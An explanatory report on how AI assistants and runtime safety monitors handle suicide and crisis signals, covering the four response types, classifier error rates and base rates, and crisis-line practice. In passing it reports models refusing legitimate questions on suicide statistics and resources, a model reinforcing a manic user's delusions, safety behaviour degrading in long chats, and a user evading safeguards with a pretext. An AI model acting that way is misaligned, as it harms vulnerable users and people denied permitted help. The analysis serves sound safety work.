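# How a conversational assistant should respond when a safety monitor fires mid-conversation

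## What a safety tripwire is, and the four ways to respond

Companies that offer conversational assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use runtime monitors to check conversations as they happen. A runtime monitor is a program, usually a small AI classifier, that scores a conversation for danger. A tripwire is the rule that triggers an action once the score passes a set threshold. The action may range from showing a helpline number beside the chat to locking the conversation. The user may be in crisis, or may only have used a figure of speech.

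An invented case shows the range. A man has talked to an assistant for an hour about the job he lost in the spring. He began with his CV, moved on to the mortgage, and then asked how to tell his father. Now he writes: "Honestly, they'd all be better off without me." The sentence sets off the tripwire. Any of these could appear on his screen next:

| Response | What he sees |
|---|---|
| Hard stop | "This conversation has ended for safety reasons. You can no longer send messages here." The text box is grey. |
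| Scripted fallback | A banner: "Support is available. Trained counsellors are free to talk at any hour." Below it are buttons to call or text. |
| Handoff | "I'd like to bring in a person. A crisis counsellor can join this chat in a few minutes, and I'll stay until they answer. Shall I connect you?" |
| Limited mode | "I'm going to leave the CV for now, because that last sentence worries me. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? We can keep talking either way." |

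### From message to action

The first step is to decide what text the monitor reads. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish between the single message, the whole conversation, a series of conversations, the account, and signals from outside the account. The man's sentence could be ordinary self-pity on its own, but it is more worrying after an hour of talk about debt and shame. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the same reason for training the model to interpret ambiguous requests in light of earlier signs of distress. The company also described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time.

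Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* defines a classifier as "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations". Suppose it outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. A high *s* means that the text resembles the examples of danger the classifier learned from. The score is not the probability that this man will hurt himself, since he may be in great danger and write mildly, or be in little danger and write alarmingly.

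The developer then picks a threshold *t*, and the tripwire fires whenever *s* ≥ *t*. If the man's sentence scores 0.62, the tripwire fires at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A developer can also set several thresholds, such as a low one for showing a banner and a high one for review by staff. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous cases but causes more false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how severe content was, and that ChatGPT had shown text that should have been blocked. OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds to address this.

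After choosing a threshold and an action, designers still have to plan for the next turn, which they can easily neglect. If the man types something back instead of closing the window, the monitor scores the conversation again. Designers need to decide beforehand whether a second alarm repeats the first action or triggers a different one, and whether to tell the model about the alarm at all. If the developer doesn't tell it, the model may go back to working on the CV while a suicide-prevention banner appears beside its reply.

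A monitor can read the assistant's draft instead of the user's messages. OpenAI described classifiers that detect replies that go against the model's safety training, and software that then blocks them, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. Whether a tripwire on the draft fires depends on how well the model answers, so an innocent question can lead to an alert and an alarming message may not.

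### What the model has learned and what the software imposes

All of this machinery sits around the model, but the model also has trained responses that need no tripwire. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, shift into supportive language, and refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international helpline directory elsewhere. So a crisis number in the middle of a ChatGPT reply may have come from the model alone, while a banner comes from the product around it. Saltz and Leibowicz call these the model layer and the product layer, and add a policy layer for the company's rules and its human and automated reviews.

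The two kinds of safeguard fail differently. Trained behaviour can fade as a conversation grows. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its training should have ruled out. With software outside the model, the same score triggers the same action however long the conversation gets. But a fixed action can't take account of the father or the mortgage, and it depends entirely on a score that may be wrong. Users and outside researchers testing the product often can't tell which layer produced what they saw, which makes it hard to know what to repair.

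### The four responses

A **hard stop** ends or locks the conversation so that the user can no longer get a reply in it. Refusing one request is not a hard stop if the user can continue the conversation. The literature uses the term more loosely. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a 2025 paper by McBain and colleagues that calls referrals to a suicide hotline "hard stops", though such a referral may or may not close the chat.

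A **scripted fallback** is a fixed, pre-approved message or banner that the product shows in place of the model's reply or beside it. Anthropic's banner appears beside the reply and offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline, or resources for the user's country. ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, supplies the contents. Google's published approach for Gemini, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarised it in early 2026, was closer to replacing the reply. If a prompt had a high probability of self-harm or suicide, Gemini was to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

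A **handoff** passes the person to a human. In a warm handoff, whoever is passing the person on stays until the human answers, while a cold handoff only gives a number. A banner with a telephone number is therefore both a scripted fallback and a cold handoff. The human does not have to be a professional. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that, after staff review, alerts a friend or relative whom the user chose in advance.

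**Limited mode** is based on graceful degradation, the engineering practice of keeping a damaged system running with fewer functions. A chatbot in limited mode keeps talking, but turns off its risky functions and keeps its supportive ones. It might stop a role-play and refuse to give details on dangerous subjects, but still listen, ask direct questions and help the man write to his sister. The switch can happen without the user seeing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Whether this counts as limited mode depends on which functions the safer model keeps.

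Any of the four responses can be accompanied by a referral, meaning a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. If we know only that an assistant "provides crisis resources", we therefore know little about how it responds to the person afterwards.

### What the monitors look for

Companies describe suicide and self-harm more fully than any other category. The signs range from a plain statement of intent to hints. Saltz and Leibowicz include feeling like a burden on others among the hints, and the man's sentence expresses that feeling. An alarm in this category doesn't always concern the person typing. In its self-harm protocol for Claude, Anthropic also wants its systems to recognise users who are trying to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, so a worried sister or a novelist may also see the banner.

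Conversations involving harm to others usually set off a different process. OpenAI sends them to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. As of August 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

Signs of psychosis or mania are harder to spot, because the user may mention no harm and may sound happy. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, for instance through delusions, and mania is abnormally high energy and confidence, often with very little sleep. OpenAI's example is someone who has not slept for two nights, believes they are invincible, and says they can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions.

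A user who describes a medical emergency, such as the symptoms of a stroke, needs to be told to call an ambulance immediately, and a counselling line is the wrong referral. Either the child or an adult may disclose child abuse. The list is longer for teenagers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for teens* names eating disorders and dangerous activities among the higher-risk areas.

The last category is misuse, which covers attempts to use the assistant for fraud, hacking, weapons or exploitation. Some company monitoring began as a search for misuse. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The natural response to a fraudster is to block the request and close the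 account.

A person in distress can also set off a misuse alarm. Someone who asks how to hurt themselves is both requesting forbidden content and showing that they may be in danger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* puts self-harm intent and self-harm instructions in separate test categories, which is sensible for grading a model's replies, but a real user can belong in both. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who used a pretext to get around a chatbot's safeguards while he was actively suicidal. He would have looked like a rule-breaker to a misuse monitor. A frightened man with delusions of persecution may threaten his neighbours, and a girl who describes what an uncle did to her may use words that trigger a filter for exploitation material. The consequences can reach beyond one chat. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026)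 includes a notice to parents when the company deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. The notice at least alerts an adult, but the teenager has still lost the assistant.

### Vulnerable users, and how many there are

A vulnerable user is someone whom a bad response could seriously hurt because of their state or situation at that moment, such as a person in acute distress or losing touch with reality, a child, or someone with nobody else to turn to. Group membership is a weaker guide. Saltz and Leibowicz name young people, LGBTQ+ people, veterans and the elderly among the populations that need particular attention, but most people in these groups are not in crisis on a given evening, and many people in crisis are outside them. People can also move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. Most AI systems can't see a person's history of suicide attempts and self-harm,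 which is the strongest predictor of suicide.

The best-known estimates of how common such users are come from the October 2025 post in which OpenAI reported the rerouting. The company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania emergencies. The same person can appear in more than one category, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

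ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate amounts to roughly 1.2 million people a week and the second to some 560,000. The first figure is the basis for the ABC7 News headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. By February 2026, the weekly count had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had held, that would mean over 1.3 million and about 630,000 people. By August, the company was reporting more than a billion users, according to the Chinese news item *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (凤凰网, 2026), but without a weekly figure to apply the percentages to.

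It is unknown whether the rates held, because OpenAI's posts on the subject from February and May 2026 give no new percentages, though the two from May call such cases rare. The company warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially, since small differences in how such rare events are measured can change the result considerably. The figures are enough to show that the man's situation is routine for a large provider. They can't show whether things are getting better or worse, and they don't count how many of these people were at imminent risk, which is a crisis worker's judgement that someone is likely to act on suicidal intent very soon unless something is done.

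### Why the choice is hard

The assistant must not help the man hurt himself. That duty alone favours saying less, and locking the chat fully satisfies it, at least within that chat. But he has spent an hour confiding in the assistant, and it must not abandon him either. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a safety system causes when it cuts off an emotional conversation without transition. They argue that the break can feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help later. Their paper is conceptual, built on counselling theory and users' accounts, so it doesn't establish how common or severe the harm is. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly write that cutting off someone in crisis "may in itself constitute 'harm.'"

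A clinician who knew whether the man meant to die tonight could probably reconcile the two duties. The assistant has only one sentence and an hour of text to go on. He may be thinking about suicide, he may be ashamed and exaggerating, or he may mean that he should move out for a while. A hard stop would leave him alone if he is suicidal and punish him for his wording if he isn't. A banner does little harm if he is merely ashamed, though he may feel that the assistant has stopped listening. He needs a counsellor if he is suicidal, but bringing one in may alarm him if he isn't, and crisis lines would need enough staff to respond to every such sentence. Continuing the conversation works well if he isn't suicidal, and it lets the assistant ask what he meant, but if he is, he is still talking to software that can't help him in person.

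## How often the alarm is wrong, and what that implies for the response

The right response to the man's sentence depends partly on how often alarms like the one it triggered are correct. Most are probably false, even with a good monitor, because the danger is rare among the people being monitored. Defining a correct alarm first helps in estimating how many are false.

### What a monitor has to recognise

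Partnership on AI has published two documents relevant to how a chatbot developer can tell who needs help. Neither gives developers a rule to follow, and the primer by Saltz and Leibowicz describes more detailed guidance as still to come. The primer starts from how clinicians combine several kinds of evidence, including language. To interpret hints like the man's, it draws on the interpersonal theory of suicide, the theory that the wish to die can develop in someone who feels both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. The man has expressed only the first feeling. Clinicians also consider circumstances such as a recent stressful event, isolation, past trauma and access to means, and they give the most weight to past attempts and self-harm. The primer leaves open whether, and how far, AI systems should use such predictors.

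It also warns against treating risk as yes-or-no. Its scale runs from self-harm that relieves emotional pain without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent and preparation, to an attempt. A monitor either fires or doesn't, so its developer has to choose the point on this scale at which it fires. That choice is harder because close family, treatment and reasons for living can protect a person who has many risk factors, and a monitor trained only on signs of danger will miss them. The man's wish to talk to his father may be one of these protective factors.

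Some specialists doubt that anyone should grade risk this way. Saltz and Leibowicz report the concern that a person labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and that a person labelled "high-risk" may have already calmed down and then come to harm in the mental health system. They quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* also rates the predictive power of any assessment as low, and adds that companies struggle to detect risk across cultures.

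Researchers measure a monitor's accuracy by comparing its output with clinicians' labels of what a text contains. A "true" alarm therefore means that the person expressed suicidal thoughts or another sign of crisis, whether or not they would have acted.

### One message or the whole conversation

The simplest monitor scores each message by itself, which is fast and takes little compute but leaves out the hour of conversation before the man's sentence. A developer can instead give the monitor the last few messages, or have it rescore the entire conversation at every turn, which takes more compute as the conversation grows.

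*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) suggests that scoring turns separately can work well on average. It audited the chatbot's side of the conversation, using an AI judge to score each exchange alone, and found that the average closely tracked the score for the full conversation. But it acknowledges that this method can't show how earlier turns change the meaning of a later one. Turns whose meaning depends on earlier ones are often the ones that matter for a tripwire.

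A monitor can also be wrong about when risk began. The safety system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn at which the risk first appeared. If an alarm fires three turns late in a live conversation, the assistant has already sent three replies to a person in danger, though the same delay would hardly matter in an audit the following week. The system held up as conversations grew, but the longest group ran to only 18 turns, and someone who has been typing for an hour may have passed that.

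Repeated alarms in one conversation add some evidence of a real problem, but they are not independent of one another. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) covered 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that once a risk factor had appeared in one reply, it tended to recur in the next. If users' messages cluster in the same way, a novelist whose chapter sets off a false alarm will probably set off another a page later.

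OpenAI's safety summaries carry context from one chat to another. In tests on difficult cases, OpenAI reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The company didn't publish the starting levels, and these results measure ChatGPT's replies, not a monitor's accuracy. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which is good, but an error in a summary could still carry a false alarm into a later chat.

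### Where the errors come from

A lot of harmless text resembles the dangerous examples a classifier was trained on. For example, someone who writes that another budget meeting will kill them is usually complaining about the meeting. Irony also causes classifiers to miss real danger, because people sometimes joke about suicidal thoughts they really have.

With fiction, it isn't always clear what should count as an error. Anthropic's classifier is working as designed when it triggers a banner beside a novelist's chapter, even if the novelist considers it a mistake. The company's post reports how appropriately Claude replies to test prompts, but gives no error rate for the classifier.

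Bereaved people write about death, guilt and how pointless the coming weeks seem. A widow who tells an assistant that she would rather be with her husband may be describing grief, a wish to die, or both. A developer can't safely prevent false alarms by having the monitor ignore grief, because some bereaved people are in danger.

Nurses, teachers and researchers ask about suicide because their work requires it. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a RAND study by McBain and colleagues in which Gemini refused to give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Those were the models' own replies, but separate filters make similar mistakes. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on high-risk medical questions in general. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked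 more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked almost no harmless queries, but it stopped only 46% of the harmful ones. A block also prevents the model from writing a more considered refusal.

Missed cases often come from language that looks harmless. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the monitor did not fire, but the conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

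### What the published figures measure

Researchers describe a monitor's accuracy with two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which it fires, and specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it does not fire. Raising the threshold for firing raises specificity but lowers sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, so neither figure means much without the other.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter made by their employer, the health company Verily, with two general-purpose monitors, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA. They tested the monitors on 1,800 messages that Verily had generated with language models and 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Clinicians labelled both sets.

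| Monitor | Sensitivity, Verily set | Specificity, Verily set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA set | Specificity, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The Verily set was an easy test for a crisis filter. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the risk outright, and its harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, with no category for jokes, novels or grief. The set was less fair to the general-purpose tools, because its crises included problems, such as neglect and psychosis, that not all of those tools cover. The Verily filter's false-alarm rate was under 1% on this set and about 14% on the NVIDIA set. NVIDIA's tool may have had an advantage on the NVIDIA set, since NVIDIA had used some of the messages to train it.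 In both sets, half the messages were crises, and none came with any surrounding conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues studied 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. In Ash's live monitor, a fast model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower one checks the flags before a banner appears. To find out what the monitor missed, the researchers ran a separate AI judge over each conversation four times. The judge flagged 800 conversations, of which the monitor had caught 456. Psychologists read the rest and confirmed 80 missed cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Even if all 456 were genuine, the monitor caught only about 85% of the genuine cases the judge flagged (456 of 536). Ash's conversational model still gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

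Clinicians who didn't know the judge's verdicts also read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six genuine cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only six of its eleven alarms were correct. With only six genuine cases in the sample, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

In the audit's September sample of 10,000 conversations, one flag in the judge's four runs was enough to send a conversation towards review, and 576 conversations met that threshold. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the December sample the researchers required three flags out of four. The stricter rule would have cut September's 576 to 258. Among the 318 it would have dropped, the reviewers found nobody with suicidal thoughts or self-harm who had gone without crisis resources. The stricter threshold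 seems worthwhile here, though Slingshot AI employs several of the researchers and Ash's own model was providing a second safeguard.

### A crisis banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

Outsiders can also test a safety monitor that a company has already released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Seven of their scenarios involved patients with suicidal thoughts, including someone who had just lost a job, a sleep-deprived new parent, and a person whose antidepressants had failed. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of the 14 resulting vignettes 16 times, varying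 the patient's race and sex, whether relatives or friends had played the problem down, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care.

According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the 988 crisis line, appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Each of the 14 vignettes was run 16 times. The banner appeared every time for two vignettes, 7 times for a third, twice for a fourth, and never for the other ten.

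The pairs of vignettes are more revealing than the total because they suggest that details with no bearing on the danger determined whether the banner appeared. One patient, aged 27, had been thinking about a specific method. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only his symptoms and history, and never when it also included normal laboratory results, which made him no safer. The effect was reversed for the patient whose antidepressants had failed. The banner appeared 16 times when the message included the findings and 7 times when it didn't.

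Ramaswamy and colleagues also concluded that the banner was "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity", appearing less reliably for patients who had identified a method. The evidence for this is weaker. By the supplement's grouping, the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had identified a method and two of the six in which the patient had active thoughts but no method, both from the antidepressant scenario. The test shows that the banner was unpredictable, but it would take many more scenarios to show that it was inverted.

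ChatGPT Health still addressed the problem when the banner didn't appear. All 32 replies to the 27-year-old advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians had judged acceptable. The prompts required an answer in a fixed format with one of four letters, which few real users would request, and OpenAI may have changed the tripwire since January.

### Why most alarms are false

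Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which are illustrative figures but in the range of published ones. Suppose also that the prevalence is 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Out of 100,000 users, 150 belong to this group. The monitor fires for 135 of them and misses 15. Of the remaining 99,850 users, 1% set it off by mistake, which makes about 999 false alarms. There are some 1,134 alarms in all, and 135 are true:

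P(danger given an alarm) = (0.0015 × 0.90) / (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

An alarm therefore has about a 12% chance of being correct. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Catching every dangerous case would raise the chance that an alarm is true to only 13%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 57%. Specificity is also what dropped when the Verily filter was tested on unfamiliar messages. Nelson and colleagues projected that 72% of the filter's alarms would be true if 2% of messages were crises. If 0.15% were crises, about 16% of alarms would be true at the same accuracy, and about 1% at the accuracy the filter showed on the NVIDIA set.

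The share of correct alarms also depends on whether the monitor scores users or messages. The 0.15% is for users in a week, while OpenAI's figure for messages was 0.05%. If a monitor scored every message with the accuracy assumed above, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. However, the 0.15% leaves out people who have passive thoughts of death but no plan. Some of the 999 "false" alarms would be about these people, who might be glad of a helpline number.

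If a human reviewer then reads each flagged conversation, confirming 90% of the true alarms and dismissing 95% of the false ones, the reviewer confirms about 122 of the 135 true alarms and about 50 of the 999 false ones. A confirmed alarm then has about a 71% chance of being true.

However, the reviewer wrongly dismisses 13 or 14 people in danger, so the two stages together miss 28 or 29 of the 150, compared with 15 for the monitor alone. With 900 million weekly users, reviewers would also have to check about ten million alarms a week.

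The 71% also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, which is probably too optimistic. Both read the same words, so a deadpan joke that fools the classifier may also fool a tired reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the 71% would fall to about 38%. Confirming 90% of the true alarms may also be too optimistic, since Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

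### When an alarm is reason enough to act

Whether a 12% chance justifies a response depends on what the response does to the people it reaches. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when it is real, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, both in the same units and both compared with doing nothing. Acting has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which simplifies to:

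*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A card with a helpline number may do a fair amount of good for someone in danger, and it slightly annoys everyone else. With invented weights of *B* = 20 for the benefit and *C* = 1 for the annoyance, showing it is justified when the probability that the person is in danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. Alerting an outside person, such as a relative, could do much more good, but a false alert can expose private thoughts and damage a relationship. With *B* = 50 and *C* = 25, the threshold rises to 25/75, or about 33%.

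By these weights, the monitor's alarm at 12% justifies the card but falls far short of justifying the alert. Once the reviewer confirms it, at 71%, both are justified. If the reviewer's errors overlap with the monitor's and the true figure is 38%, the alert only just qualifies. The weights are guesses, and they differ between people. An alert does far more harm if it reaches an abusive parent than if it reaches a kind sister, so the developer would need to be surer before sending one to the parent.

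One threshold therefore can't serve all four responses. A threshold low enough for the card would also trigger alerts about thousands of people who were joking or grieving, and one high enough for the alert would keep the card from many people in danger. Limited mode needs its own threshold, which depends on what it switches off. Pausing a role-play does little harm to a user flagged by mistake, while refusing to discuss her dead husband does much more. A hard stop may have no suitable threshold. If cutting off a person in danger leaves them worse off, *B* is negative, and greater certainty about the danger only strengthens the case against stopping.

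To apply this, a developer has to connect the monitor's scores to probabilities by having clinicians read a sample of conversations at each score level and count the genuine alarms. If about one in eight were genuine at the score the man's sentence received, he should see a helpline number, but nobody should contact his father because of the score alone. The assistant could also ask him what he meant. The question would do little harm if he was exaggerating, and his answer would change the probability.

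## What clinicians and crisis lines do at the same moment

A trained crisis worker who heard the man's sentence would also start by asking what he meant, and would use the word "suicide" in the question. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 crisis centres, has the most complete public rules for what comes next. It has received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

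### Asking directly

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), sets two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose their own wording, but they should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat. The first question covers several days so that someone who isn't ready to talk about today can start with an earlier day. The second shows whether it is safe to keep talking, since a person who has already hurt themselves may need an ambulance first.

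In a 2005 trial in New York high schools, students whose survey asked about suicide were no more distressed afterwards than students whose survey did not, and they reported no more suicidal thoughts two days later. Madelyn Gould, a psychiatric epidemiologist at Columbia University, ran the trial with colleagues to test the common worry that asking about suicide plants the idea.

Crisis line helpers often avoid asking about suicidal thoughts unless a rule requires it. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews a study in which Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on 1,431 calls to a US crisis network in 2003 and 2004. In half of the calls, the helper never asked about suicidal thoughts. In a 2014 study of ten Californian hotlines, helpers at those belonging to the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls,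 and helpers at the others asked in 52%.

Gatekeeper training teaches people who aren't clinicians, such as teachers, clergy and managers, to ask directly about suicide, because they often meet a person in distress before any clinician does. In the best-known course, Question, Persuade, Refer, the gatekeeper asks the question, listens, persuades the person to accept help, and then helps them reach it, preferably by making the call with them or going along. Gatekeepers don't have to judge how severe the risk is.

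### Grading the answer

Clinicians do have to judge severity, and many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. It has five levels of suicidal thinking:

| Level | What the person reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead | "Some mornings I wish I hadn't woken up." |
| 2 | Thoughts of suicide, without a method | "I've thought about killing myself, but never about how." |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, without intent | "I've thought about how, but I wouldn't do it." |
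| 4 | Some intent to act, without a worked-out plan | "Part of me means to do it. I haven't planned anything." |
| 5 | A specific plan and the intent to carry it out | "I know when and how, and I'm going to." |

The clinician rates behaviour separately, including past attempts and preparations such as writing a goodbye letter. On the short screening version, clinicians commonly treat level 4 or 5, or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, as high risk.

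The man's sentence doesn't fit any level. He has said that he is a burden, but not that he wishes to be dead, so nobody can grade his risk until somebody asks him about that. Raters with enough information can apply the scale consistently. In *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, six psychologists re-rated calls to a telephone service and reached an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This figure measures how consistently they rated the calls, not how well their ratings predicted who would later attempt suicide.

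A crisis line also needs to know how soon a caller might attempt suicide. 988 counsellors consider four things: desire to die, intent, capability (which includes access to means, past attempts and intoxication), and buffers such as family or plans for the future. According to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), desire alone is fairly common and doesn't amount to imminent risk. Risk is less certain when desire is combined with either intent or capability, and buffers may then be decisive. When desire, intent and capability are all present, buffers may make no difference. The model guides the counsellor's judgement but doesn't replace it, and Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how well its parts identify imminent risk.

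### Choosing the least intrusive step

Once counsellors have judged the risk, they must choose the least invasive step that can keep the person safe. Gould and colleagues show what this looks like in practice. In 2012, 132 helpers at eight US centres filled in a form after each call from someone they considered to be at imminent risk, 491 calls in all. More than one step was possible in a call:

- In 44% of calls, the caller agreed to do something to reduce the danger, such as working on a safety plan.
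- In 29%, the caller agreed to a follow-up call from the centre.
- In 26%, the caller agreed to involve a friend, relative or other third party.
- In 19%, the caller agreed to an emergency visit from police, sheriff or ambulance crews.
- In 25%, the helper sent emergency services without the caller's agreement.

In 39% of the calls, the helper judged that the risk had fallen enough that no rescue was needed. These people had been in the most serious category at some point in the call, and talking, with a plan or a promised follow-up, was enough for the moment. But the helpers were assessing their own work, and nobody checked with the callers afterwards.

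Helpers acted without consent in 18% of calls with an engaged caller and 54% of calls with a poorly engaged one. Some of that gap must come from the callers themselves, since someone who is intoxicated or in the middle of an attempt is harder to engage. Still, the gap is a good reason for counsellors to build a connection before they discuss emergency services.

### The safety plan

Clinicians used to ask suicidal patients to promise not to hurt themselves. *Safety Planning*, a review of discharge practice in psychiatric hospitals, found no evidence that these "no-suicide contracts" work, and a patient who has signed one may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. Clinicians have largely replaced them with the safety plan developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. It is a short written list, in the person's own words, of what to do when a crisis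 begins. They start at the top and move down if a step doesn't help enough, though they can go straight to professional help in an emergency. The man's plan might look like this:

1. **Warning signs.** He notices that he has stopped answering messages and keeps adding up what he owes.
2. **Things he can do alone.** He walks to the harbour, or repairs something.
3. **People and places that take his mind off it.** He goes to the café where he knows the owner. He doesn't have to tell anyone how he feels.
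4. **People he can ask for help.** He rings his sister and tells her it is a bad night.
5. **Professionals and services.** He has his doctor's number, a crisis line and the address of the nearest emergency department.
6. **A safer home.** He and his sister agree how to put distance between him and anything he has thought of using to hurt himself.

He can do the first two steps alone, which matters at four in the morning, when other people may be hard to reach. The sixth step delays his access to the means of suicide, and it can help even if he forgets everything else on the list. Suicidal crises are often brief, so the delay can last longer than the worst of the crisis.

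The clinician's main job is to ask the patient whether he would really take each step in the safety plan and what might stop him. If he says he would never ring his sister, they find someone else. Mental Health Minnesota, a 988 centre, tells its counsellors in its *988 policies and procedures* to develop a plan before they call in other services. But *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (2025) found that a plan may not meet every caller's needs, and that a caller's circumstances can make planning difficult.

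### Sending help without consent

Counsellors on the 988 crisis line may send emergency services against a person's wishes only as a last resort. Either a suicide attempt must already be in progress, or the person must be at imminent risk and still unwilling or unable to act for their own safety after the counsellor has tried to calm the situation and agree on something less invasive. If either condition is met, the policy requires the counsellor to act. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours, and the centre must confirm that help reached the person. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive option would have worked.

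The network introduced rules on imminent risk because helpers had been doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues listened to 33 calls during which a suicide attempt was in progress. Helpers were known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight the caller changed their mind. The researchers observed no reduction in the danger in the other 19. In the 2012 study, emergency services were sent in 76 of 99 such calls. This is a large increase, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods.

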